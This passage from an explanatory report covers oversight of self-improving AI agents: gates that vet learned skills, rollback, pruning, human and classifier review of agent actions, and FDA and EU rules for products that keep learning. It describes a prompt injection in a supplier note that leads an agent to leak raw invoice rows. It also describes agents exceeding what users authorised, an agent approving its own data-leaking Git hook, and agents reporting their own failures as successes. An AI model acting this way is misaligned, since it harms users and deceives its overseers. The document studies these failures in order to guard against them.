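The researchers then started from 464 programs in the toy worlds and ran each through ten rounds of updates. The table shows the share of runs that at some point became less safe than they were at the start.

| Gate | Runs that became less safe |
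|---|---|
| The original gate, which reads only task results | 30.39% |
| A model judging each candidate alone | 10.78% |
| Four model critics judging each candidate alone | 6.68% |
| DoppelVet | 0.43% |

The number of such runs fell from 141 to 2, and both of those had recovered by the end. DoppelVet also accepted 89.6% of the safe updates it could have accepted, so the drop didn't come from rejecting everything.

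The version with four critics is based on a gate from *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (2026). That gate checks a skill's format, tests it on held-out tasks, and uses a single model call to check whether the skill contains invented facts, contradicts existing skills or recommends unsafe operations. Only the last part of that call directly concerns safety. Skills that pass then go through another round together, because skills that are acceptable separately may conflict when an agent uses both.

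DoppelVet helped much less when an agent had to use its saved notes in new conversations. Rule violations fell from 40 of 176 conversations (22.7%) with the original gate to 34 (19.3%) with DoppelVet. The two notes being compared led to different outcomes in only 24 cases, and DoppelVet chose the safer note in 16 of them, compared with 11 for the original gate. A difference this small could easily change in another sample. In the toy worlds, the system can search every program in a limited set, but nobody can list every note or skill an agent might write.

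A hidden score measured side effects in the toy worlds, and a fixed program looked for forbidden tool calls in the conversations. These measurements are more consistent than a model's judgment would be, but a fixed program can find only the kinds of violation its designers listed. Duan and colleagues also tried the comparison on 600 trajectories with human-audited safety labels. The AUC rose from 0.646 to 0.771, again a smaller gain than in the toy worlds.

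### Safety gates that are also models

SafeEvolve and DoppelVet both rely on a model's judgement to decide what to keep. Kimi classified 18.8% of the skills written under SafeEvolve as unsafe, half the share without it. The quality of DoppelVet's comparisons varied considerably with the model, from an AUC of 0.721 with Qwen2.5-14B to 0.940 with GPT-5.6 Sol in the customer-service tests.

These gates are internal when the same model acts as the agent and checks the candidates, even if the check runs as a separate step. In the DoppelVet experiments, Qwen2.5-32B was the customer-service agent and also one of the nine models that compared candidates. If a model doesn't classify sending environment files to a "team" address as unsafe, it might write the Git hook and then approve it.

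A comparison also shows only which of two candidates is safer. If one expense script uploads the whole file and the other uploads only the rows with awkward dates, the second looks safer but still leaks staff names. Duan and colleagues say that preferring one update "does not certify either update as safe".

Fixed restrictions can catch some unsafe skills without a model's judgement. If the company tests both versions of `clean_expense_export` on a machine with no internet access, the version that needs the online converter fails, so an ordinary task score is enough to distinguish them. The same restriction has to apply when the skill is in use, since a script could behave differently once it can reach the network. A Git hook that has to contact the team's own server can't run with all access blocked, so someone has to list the permitted addresses and keep the list where the agent can't change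 it.

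## Committing first and correcting later

All the gates so far test a skill before the agent relies on it. The company could instead commit `clean_expense_export` immediately, watch how it performs on real exports, and remove it if it causes trouble. AutoSkill, one of the learning methods in Mao and colleagues' experiments, works similarly. It processes every session, whether or not the task succeeded, and adds the new skill, merges it into an existing one, or discards it. It decides mainly by whether the library already has a similar skill, not by how well the new one performs.

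### The case against a strict gate

Real use supplies evidence that a test set can lack. The accountants' ten corrected exports come from existing offices and the current software. Over the next year, the agent will also handle files from new offices, layouts that change after an update, and hand-edited spreadsheets. Real use also provides more tasks. By the earlier calculation, detecting a ten-point improvement takes about 300 tasks for each version. Few companies could prepare that many for a test, but a busy finance team might get through them in a year.

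Gates also reject good skills, such as a year-end script when no test file covers that period. Wu and colleagues' strict error budget rejected most of the useful changes when improvements were small. These mistakes stay hidden because nobody sees what a rejected skill would have done, whereas a bad skill in use produces failures that somebody may notice.

A library of text and code is also easy to restore. Deleting a skill or going back to last week's version takes seconds and leaves the other skills unchanged. This can make a gate that needs forty tests for each candidate, like Tang and colleagues', seem excessive.

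Li says that gates based on later use are realistic and require few resources, but warns that they may admit harmful skills before enough evidence has built up. How much damage those skills do depends largely on how quickly someone finds and removes them.

### From trial to rollback

A system that commits first needs some machinery to correct its mistakes. For the expense script, it could work like this:

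1. *Versioning.* The system saves each change as a new version instead of overwriting the old one. *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (2026) describes an agent that records every creation, edit or deletion of a skill as a separate Git commit, along with the task that prompted it. In *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (2026), the agent loads only the newest version of a skill, but older ones stay on disk so that developers can replay earlier runs.
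2. *Provisional status.* The system marks the script as on trial. Li describes gates that make a trial skill permanent only after a set amount of use. During the trial, the company could restrict the script to London exports.
3. *Shadow library.* A more cautious company can keep trial skills in a second library that the agent uses only on copies of real tasks. The agent cleans the Chicago export without the script and sends the result to the accountants, then cleans a copy with the script. If the two files disagree about a date, someone can investigate before anybody relies on the script. This doubles the work, and it doesn't suit tasks with outside effects, such as making a payment.
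4. *Monitoring by skill.* The system logs which version the agent loaded, whether the agent followed it, and how the task turned out. *SkillWiki* (2026) uses usage statistics and failure patterns in this way to assess each skill's health.
5. *Quarantine.* If the record looks bad, the system stops loading the script but keeps it for examination.
6. *Retirement.* The system removes skills that are obsolete or redundant from the active library. *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* also limits the library to 50 active skills.
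7. *Rollback.* The system restores the version from before the bad commit. Li describes a system called PSN that accepts changes tentatively and reverts them if success on recent tasks falls by more than 20%.

Monitoring is the hardest of these to get right. Suppose one export in ten comes from an American office, and the script ruins all of those. Overall success might fall from 90% to 80%, too small a drop to trigger PSN's rule. The company would have to monitor results by office to see the problem.

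How often an agent uses a skill doesn't show whether the skill helps. Li reports that on SkillFlow-Bench, a benchmark for skills that agents write and revise over a series of tasks, Kimi K2.5 had a skill-use rate of 67% but gained 0.6 percentage points. GPT-5.3 Codex did 6 points worse with skills than without them.

Monitoring also requires a reliable way to tell whether each task succeeded. If the agent reports its own results, it will probably record the Chicago export as a success. Committing first therefore only postpones the need for outside evidence.

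### What upkeep did in AutoRefine

Qiu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRefine*, tested what happens to a library without regular upkeep. Their system extracts new "patterns" after every ten tasks. A pattern is either a skill or a subagent, which is a specialised agent for part of a task, such as booking a hotel. The system counts how often it retrieves each pattern ($r$), how often the agent actually uses it ($u$), and how many of those uses occur in successful tasks ($s$). It then calculates

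$$\text{score}=\frac{s}{u+0.01}\times\log(1+u)\times\left(1+\frac{u}{r+0.01}\right)$$

A pattern scores higher if it accompanies success and if the agent uses it often and seldom ignores it after retrieval. After 10 tasks, and again each time the task count doubles, the system deletes the lowest-scoring 20% of patterns and merges near-duplicates. A bad pattern that arrives just after the check at 640 tasks could therefore stay until task 1,280.

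Qiu and colleagues switched off pruning and merging on 180 travel-planning tasks.

| Measure | With upkeep | Without upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| Plans that met every requirement | 35.6% | 31.1% |
| Patterns in the library | about 24 | 108 |
| Share of retrieved patterns that the agent used | 0.71 | 0.08 |

Without upkeep, the library grew to 4.5 times the size, and the agent ignored more than nine in ten of the patterns it retrieved. Results fell by only 4.5 percentage points, or eight plans out of 180, which chance might explain. The agent seems to have coped with the clutter mostly by ignoring it, which may not work in a larger library. Li cites a controlled study in which performance fell sharply once a simple, unstructured library held more than about 64 to 128 skills.

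Writing the patterns carefully mattered more than maintaining them afterwards. When the system extracted patterns from single tasks instead of comparing ten at a time, the pass rate fell to 18.3%, a drop nearly four times as large as the one from stopping maintenance.

Pruning can also remove rare but valuable skills, just as a strict gate can reject them. Without upkeep, the share of plans that met all the explicit requirements, such as a budget limit, rose from 38.9% to 44.4%. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the larger library sometimes held a useful pattern for an unusual case. The formula makes this plausible, because a year-end script that the agent has retrieved once and used successfully once scores half as much as a script that it has retrieved 40 times and used 20 times, with 8 failures. The system might therefore delete the year-end script before the next year-end.

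Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, got less encouraging results when they built their own version of AutoRefine. They compared it with a library that stored lessons without AutoRefine's upkeep, using two models on three benchmarks. AutoRefine did better in one of the six comparisons, tied in one and did worse in four. The two systems also wrote and retrieved lessons differently, so the upkeep may not explain the worse results. Still, AutoRefine's own experiment is weak support for the idea that a system can commit lessons freely and rely on pruning to correct mistakes later.

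### Skill technical debt

Programmers use the term "technical debt" for defects that cause little trouble at first but make later work harder. *SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) applies the term to skill libraries. For example, two scripts that do nearly the same job may both work, but the agent has to choose between them, and a developer who fixes one may forget the other. SkillOps scores each skill on five measures and applies a matching repair.

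| Measure | Problem it looks for | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | Recent tasks rarely use the skill successfully | Retire it if the library has a duplicate |
| Redundancy | Several skills do the same job | Merge them |
| Compatibility | The skill's output doesn't fit the next skill's input | Add an adapter that converts it |
| Failure risk | The skill often fails | Rewrite it using the error records |
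| Validation gap | Nothing checks the skill's output | Add a check |

SkillOps retires a little-used skill only if it has a duplicate, so it would keep the year-end script. One pass of its rules over 2,000 skills takes less than a second and needs almost no calls to a language model.

Song and colleagues tested the system on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. With a library of 200 skills, the full system succeeded on 79.5% of tasks, compared with 71.9% without library upkeep. With 1,000 skills, the rates were 80.0% and 72.4%. The agent's planner in these tests was designed to use SkillOps' structured skill records. When they cleaned a library with SkillOps and gave it to seven other agents, success rates rose by between 0 and 2.9 percentage points. They describe a library of 200 as containing only human-curated skills, so there may have been little to repair.

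The tests also don't closely resemble ordinary use. A task counted as a success if the agent's list of steps exactly matched a reference list, and the agent didn't have to carry out the steps. To build libraries of more than 229 skills, the researchers added deliberately damaged copies of skills, with faults such as missing checks and wrong interfaces. SkillOps has rules for detecting several of these faults. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they need to test the system on records from agents in long-term use.

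The rules would probably miss the date error in `clean_expense_export`, because the script's recorded failure rate stays at zero unless someone marks the Chicago file as wrong.

### When it pays to check first

The choice between checking first and correcting later depends on costs that a company can estimate. Here is an illustration with invented figures. A new skill is harmful with probability 0.1, and each use of a harmful skill costs £50. The company detects a harmful skill after 20 uses. If it commits everything, the expected harm per candidate is

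$$0.1\times 50\times 20=100$$

A gate costs £5 per candidate and catches 80% of harmful skills. It also rejects 20% of good skills, which are worth £200 each. Its total expected cost is

$$5+\underbrace{0.1\times 0.2\times 50\times 20}_{\text{harmful skills that pass}}+\underbrace{0.9\times 0.2\times 200}_{\text{good skills rejected}}=5+20+36=61$$

The company should therefore check first. But if it could detect a harmful skill after 5 uses, committing first would cost £25 and checking first would cost £46 ($5+5+36$), so it should commit the skill and monitor it.

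With these figures, the gate is cheaper if a fault takes more than about ten uses to detect. If each harmful use has the same independent chance $q$ of exposing the fault, detection takes $1/q$ uses on average, so committing first is cheaper only if the company notices at least one harmful use in ten. A company can estimate $q$ by planting known errors and counting how many its staff or monitoring system find.

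The illustration also assumes that every harmless skill is worth £200, which makes rejection look expensive, but rejecting a useless skill costs nothing. Li reports a test of 49 public software skills in which 39 brought no improvement, three made results worse and seven helped. If a company's candidates were like these and the other figures stayed the same, checking first would be cheaper whenever detection took five uses or more.

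Even immediate detection can come too late if a skill does serious harm on its first use. Suppose a harmful skill costs the company £2,000 the first time it runs, perhaps by sending bank details to an outside server. Committing first then costs $0.1\times 2{,}000=200$ per candidate, while the gate costs $5+40+36=81$. A shadow library wouldn't prevent this leak unless the company also blocked the agent's internet access, because the script would send out real details from the copy.

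### Where rollback fails

After a rollback, the company can still correct the spreadsheets that a bad skill has damaged, but it can't take back staff details sent to a stranger's server, and it may not recover a mistaken payment.

Rollback also may not reach other copies of the skill. If the London team's agent shares `clean_expense_export` with the agents in Madrid and Paris, restoring London's library leaves two copies in use, perhaps under different names or with local edits. Chen and colleagues argue more generally that an attack needs only one successful route, whereas recovery has to cover every place where the bad influence could become active again. The company needs a record of which agents received each version.

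Deleting a skill can also break others that depend on it. The monthly report that calls the expense script will fail if the script disappears. To anticipate such problems, SkillOps raises the risk rating of any skill that depends on a risky one. In the experiments, switching this feature off lowered success by only half a percentage point. Song and colleagues explain that the planner did not yet use the resulting checks when choosing skills.

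A fault can also return after the skill is deleted. While the script was in the library, the agent produced trajectories in which it read every date with the day first. If it later writes a skill for travel claims from those trajectories, it may learn the same rule again. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction. To trace it, a system has to record which skills the agent had in view during each trajectory, and keep that record after deleting the skills. Wang and colleagues found associations between faulty lessons and later ones, which fits this explanation, but their data don't show that the earlier lessons caused the later faults. Chen and colleagues, who surveyed 683 papers, found little research on repairing skills that inherit faults this way, or on whether an agent stays safe once it starts learning again.

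Wang and colleagues' remedy is to store no lessons. Their agent keeps its trajectories and their outcomes, writes guidance for each new task when it seems useful, and then discards it. This agent did better than a version that stored its guidance in all four comparisons. The largest gain in success rate was from 26.7% to 54.7%, and the smallest was from 92.7% to 96.0%. Discarding the guidance leaves no skill to roll back, but the error can still remain in the trajectories. An agent that rereads how it handled the April file may again conclude that the day always comes first.

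Skills trained into a model's weights are even harder to remove, since they have no separate entry to delete. Restoring an earlier copy of the model also erases whatever else it has learned since. Some systems start with a text library and later train its contents into the model. Li warns that this can preserve mistakes along with discoveries, so it makes sense to require stronger evidence before training than before saving a text file.

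None of these mechanisms help if nobody notices the harm. If the accountants don't spot that the Chicago dates are wrong, the agent keeps using the script, and the system records each use as a success. Under AutoRefine's formula, the script's score rises with every file it damages, and the next round of pruning is more likely to delete a slower, correct script that the agent has used less.

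## What human review adds and what it costs

An accountant who reviewed `clean_expense_export` before the commit might have asked which offices it covered. She might also have skimmed the long script and approved it. Her time costs money either way, so a company needs to know which decisions require a person and how well people make them.

### What a person can supply

People can notice that a test is missing, as well as settle open questions such as the rule for repeated taxi fares. In Melnyk and Dai's example, the coding agent devised a way to count ignored travel changes only after a developer described the concern in plain language.

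Sometimes people know a rule they have never written down. Warp, a company that makes tools for programmers, has an agent that labels "issues", the bug reports and requests people file about its software. Segner (2026), in *How Warp builds self-improving agents on Claude*, describes one issue where the agent omitted the label that tells contributors they can start writing a specification. A maintainer explained what he had expected and why. The resulting rule was to apply the label to any real problem, even if nobody had settled the design. The agent could hardly have inferred this from the issue, because the rule depended on how the team liked to work.

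A person may also have to decide whether a side effect is acceptable. For example, a log can show that the expense script sends names and bank details to an online converter, but whether the company can allow this depends on what it has promised its staff and on any contract with the converter's owner.

Finally, someone has to answer for the decision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a design common to several agent platforms, in which the agent pauses before a consequential action, gives a person structured information, and resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision. But recording who decided doesn't by itself make that person responsible. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes a condition called tracing, which requires the behaviour to be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it.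 An accountant who approves a script she can't read doesn't meet that condition.

### How often people catch a bad action

Most evidence on human approval of agents concerns single actions, such as running a command, rather than new skills. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most of the commands were probably safe, so these rates don't prove that users were careless.

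Anthropic also reports a controlled test in which a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for what they thought was a coding study. The vendor replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it in 143 cases (13.6%). Auto mode, in which a model called a classifier checks actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). Only 6 of the commands that people rejected got past the classifier, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

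The testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is a likely cause, though the people who get through 50 prompts may also be those who click faster. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product. People protecting their own files might do better, but they would have to do much better to match the classifier.

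*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a study of 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. People who decided on actions one at a time approved 40.3% of those beyond the task. Some of these approvals were reasonable, such as letting the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of 34 people did. Fewer people (12 of 34) let it read their recent bank transactions.

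Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. This group blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the agent asked about an action beyond the task, they approved it two thirds of the time. Yan assigned some later participants only to this group, so the comparison wasn't fully random, but the result suggests that writing rules in advance doesn't help much if the rules postpone the decision.

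Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt didn't show what the command would do. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who tires and found that sending them every action let more dangerous actions through than sending only some. This result follows from assumptions about fatigue rather than from observing people.

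### Why expertise and reading the output are not enough

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

Expertise reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms, some with deliberately wrong AI suggestions. Inexperienced readers normally rated 79.7% of cases correctly, but only 19.8% when the suggestion was wrong. For very experienced readers, the rate fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

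Someone who reviews only an agent's output may not find the fault in its code. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes a study by Wang and Wang in which people gave a coding agent feedback on its visible results, and the agent never fully completed a task. Many internal errors can produce the same wrong result, so the reviewers could not tell the agent what to fix. The expense script's output would not even look wrong, because 3 April is a plausible date for a taxi fare.

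A reviewer may also rely on an agent's description of its skill. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that programmers may accept detailed, authoritative-looking descriptions of a code change without checking them. An agent that says its skill "converts all expense dates correctly" could mislead its reviewer in the same way, even without intending to.

No participant in these experiments reviewed a skill file before a commit. The results are evidence about attention and trust, but they don't directly estimate how many bad skills an accountant would let through.

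### Showing the reviewer what matters

Reviewers make better decisions when they have better information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that must send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead it to copy the raw invoice rows into a report. It then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that the report contains the raw rows.

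The researchers had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions about similar requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
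| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Arranging the facts around the consequence seemed to help further, but the adjusted difference from the plain log was uncertain (7.9 points fewer unsafe approvals, with a 95% interval from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more). When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers made 7 unsafe approvals out of 30 with each of these two screens. They also took about twice as long with them as with the short description.

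For the expense script, this suggests replacing "Approve new skill `clean_expense_export`?" with a statement that the script will send staff names and bank details to an outside server. The statement has to come from a record the agent can't write to. Hossain and colleagues use a monitor that tracks which files went into each new file. In a separate test, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and a reviewer would get no warning of the rest.

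*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes ways to keep reviewers attentive. A company can plant errors to see whether reviewers catch them, rotate people between tasks, and choose reviewers who understand the work. It can also keep the decision away from anyone who benefits from approval. In the finance team, the person waiting for the clean spreadsheet should therefore not approve the script.

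### Warp: reviewing skills like code

Warp treats a revised skill as a change to its software. Its agents propose edits through pull requests, which are sets of file changes that other people can inspect before merging them into the main version. For the agent that labels issues, Warp's *Build a self-improving agent* sets out a process like this:

1. The agent labels a new issue, using its current skill.
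2. If a maintainer disagrees, they change the label and explain why in a comment.
3. Once a week, a second agent runs a script that collects these corrections.
4. It looks for a general principle behind each correction and edits the skill. It may edit only the part specific to that project, and it may not write to the main version.
5. The second agent opens a pull request.
6. A person checks whether the proposed principle generalises or only patches one case, then merges the change or closes the request.
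7. If the person merges it, the first agent uses the new version on its next run.

The maintainers supply the corrections and make the final decision. They can be wrong in either role, so Segner repeats Warp's advice to limit whose feedback counts. A reviewer who merged every proposal would remove most of the protection. The guide tells users not to skip the review, because a bad change that gets merged creates more work than it saves.

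The evidence that this works comes from Warp and from a customer story on the website of Anthropic, whose models Warp uses. Neither source compares the loop with one without human approval or with a fixed skill.

### Salesforce: a loop with limits on each change

Salesforce, a business software company, has a skill that writes other skills. Sechdeva, in *Closing the Loop*, explains how the company uses comments from human reviewers to improve it:

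1. The process runs weekly, but only if there are at least 15 merged pull requests that created skills, and no earlier proposal from the loop is still open.
2. It collects the reviewers' comments and discards replies from authors and bots. A model groups repeated comments and ranks them by how often they occur and how serious they are.
3. An editing agent revises the skill-writing instructions, making at most five improvements and changing at most 100 lines.
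4. The new version faces three checks. In one, separate model sessions receive 20 requests, half of which should trigger the generated skill, with more than 80 other skills installed. In another, a program applies 21 structural rules. In the last, a model grades the quality of the writing.
5. Any regression aborts the run.
6. If there is none, the system opens a draft pull request for a person to review.

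The minimum of 15 keeps one reviewer's personal taste from becoming a general rule. The limit on changed lines keeps each proposal short enough to read. But none of the three checks, as Sechdeva describes them, measures whether the skill improves the agent's work. A skill that triggers at the right times, follows the format and reads well could still get the Chicago dates wrong.

The loop made changes in only two of six cycles. Sechdeva takes this as a sign that it was running out of things to fix, and measures success by the decline in repeated comments. But repeated comments would also decline if reviewers got tired and stopped commenting. When the company later changed its rules for skill headers, reviewers complained about the old format on five pull requests, and the loop corrected the instructions. Those reviewers had evidently noticed the outdated guidance, although Sechdeva writes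 that only the system did.

This too is a company's own account, with no controlled comparison. Salesforce already merges lower-risk files, such as test data and bot settings, without human review if they pass automated tests and a bot's review. Changes to the main skill directory still need a human reviewer, but Salesforce hopes to drop that requirement once the bot is reliable enough.

### The case for approving every commit

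Approving a skill affects many later tasks, so it makes sense to spend more time on it than on approving a single action. Suppose an accountant oversees an agent that takes 100 consequential actions a day. Reviewing them all would take 55 minutes at 33 seconds each, the median time with Hossain and colleagues' best screen. If the agent proposes one skill a day, the accountant could spend 20 minutes reviewing that instead and still save time.

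Approval at this stage also gives every skill a named owner and lets someone object that the goal itself is wrong. People may pay more attention to larger decisions. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This is only suggestive, since a user can reject a safe plan because they want something else.

However, the work of review grows with the number of candidates, and an overloaded accountant may approve skills as automatically as the testers approved commands. Even a careful reader can miss an assumption she shares with the agent. An accountant who has only worked in London might find nothing odd about a skill that reads dates with the day first. Her approval would add accountability without making the skill any more likely to work in Chicago. Tests on files from other offices would catch this fault more reliably,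 so it makes sense for her to see the results before she decides.

### The case for automatic gates

Automatic gates don't tire, and they apply the same criterion to every candidate. Skill∞ outperformed human-written skills overall without a person approving each of its skills, although people had supplied the tasks and graders. Warp's founder, Lloyd, writes in *How to build a self-improvement loop for your Skills* that an automated grader can replace human feedback where the goal is clear. Warp's *Building a skill optimization loop* describes a loop for moving software to a new platform, in which an agent runs the skill, records its failures, edits the skill and repeats.

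The main weakness of automatic gates is that they can't replace the judgements human reviewers make. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A request to "clean up" a code change, for example, doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the sample favours human judgement. Still, the misses show a model misjudging what users had authorised.

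The case is therefore strongest for skills whose whole effect a program can check. A script that converts dates in a copy of a file, with no internet access, is close to being such a skill, but the rule for repeated taxi fares is not.

### Review that scales with risk

A company can instead reserve human attention for actions that are risky or hard to undo. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent read files without further checks. It also allows edits inside the project, because programmers can inspect and reverse them through version control. A classifier reviews most other actions, including shell commands and web requests. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

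Some users draw a similar line. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer who uses auto mode for all his own coding but goes back to checking each action when Claude reviews code for other teams. Users may move toward this approach as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give it more freedom. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* adds that experienced users also interrupt it more often during complex tasks.

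Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, applies the idea to skills, treating each one as untrusted code until someone verifies it, even if it carries a valid signature. The rule covers both downloaded skills and ones the agent wrote. Each skill lists the capabilities it needs, such as deleting files or contacting a particular server, and has one of four verification levels.

| Level | Evidence about the skill | Irreversible actions that need separate approval |
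|---|---|---|
| Unverified | None | All |
| Declared | A trusted signer has examined it and vouches for its list of capabilities | Those outside the list |
| Tested | It has also passed trials with agents that try to do damage | Those outside the list |
| Formal | A program can check a proof that it stays within the list | Those outside the list |

Metere argues that without such levels, a person would have to approve every irreversible action, and overloaded operators would approve everything. The paper doesn't measure this, though the decline among Anthropic's testers gives the claim some support. With the levels, a person or a testing pipeline examines the skill once, which replaces many later approval prompts. The operator sets the level before a session starts, and the agent can't raise it.

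Under Metere's scheme, an agent needs approval to edit a loaded skill, and the new version needs fresh verification before the next session. A skill that improves every day would need verification every day. This slows learning, but it makes clear which version someone checked.

The trials for the "tested" level compare what changed with what the log records. Let $D$ be the collection of changes that actually happened to a set of files, and $S$ the changes that the log lists as approved and carried out, each described by its operation and its target. The skill passes only if

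$$D=S$$

If the expense script also deleted the original export without logging it, that deletion would be in $D$ but not in $S$, and the script would fail the check. In 27,000 simulated runs, the check caught every planted fault and raised no false alarms. This result is less impressive because the planted faults were the four kinds that the rule catches by definition.

Metere acknowledges that the check compares operations and targets but not contents, so a script that writes the wrong date to the right file passes. The check also can't detect when a skill reads data and sends it out through a hidden channel. Passing therefore means the log is accurate about which files changed, but the company still needs other evidence that the skill works.

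Scaling review with risk is also difficult because someone has to rate the risk. Writing a spreadsheet looks reversible, but someone may make a payment based on a wrong date in it. Hossain and colleagues' invoice example also shows that several permitted steps can add up to a forbidden result. The rating has to cover how people will use the output and what happens when the agent combines skills, and the agent shouldn't be the one to set it.

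### Rules for products that keep learning

Regulators have faced a similar choice with products that change after release. Requiring approval for every update would slow improvement, while allowing any update without review would make the original approval nearly meaningless. US and EU law both offer a way to approve certain kinds of change in advance.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a *predetermined change control plan* along with a medical device. Under the FDA's guidance for AI-enabled device software, finalised in December 2024, the manufacturer should describe the planned modifications, explain how it will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the plan is authorised, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, provided it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

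The EU's AI Act has a comparable rule for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 43, a provider that makes a "substantial modification" to a system has to repeat the conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. If the system continues to learn, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider specified and documented it at the first assessment.

| | FDA change control plan | EU AI Act |
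|---|---|---|
| What it covers | AI-enabled software functions of medical devices | High-risk AI systems, including many used in recruitment and credit scoring, and some AI in regulated products |
| Who assesses the planned changes | The FDA | The provider for most of the uses the Act lists, and an independent body in some other cases |
| A change within the plan | No new submission | No new assessment |
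| A change outside the plan | A new submission if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | A new assessment if the modification is substantial |

When an EU provider assesses its own learning system, the check can still be external in the sense used here, because the system doesn't set the criterion. The check is less independent than an FDA review because the provider has an interest in the result.

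Under Article 15 of the Act, providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. The FDA's plans don't state this duty in the same form. An agent runs this risk when it learns from spreadsheets it has already filled with wrong dates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that Article 14 also requires overseers to remain aware of their possible tendency to over-rely on a system's output.

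Most agent skills fall outside both medical device regulation and the EU AI Act's high-risk rules. This includes most skills for office work or programming, such as cleaning expense claims or tidying a spreadsheet. An agent that learned to rank job applicants, however, could well come under the Act's high-risk rules once they apply.

A company can still borrow the idea. Its plan could let the agent revise how the expense script reads dates, as long as each version passes on the accountants' corrected files, while a named person decides on any change to network access or the rule for repeated fares. This would work less well for skills that nobody foresaw. A manufacturer can describe in advance how it expects to retrain a program that reads X-rays, but an agent may teach itself a procedure the plan doesn't cover, and the company would have to decide about that skill separately.
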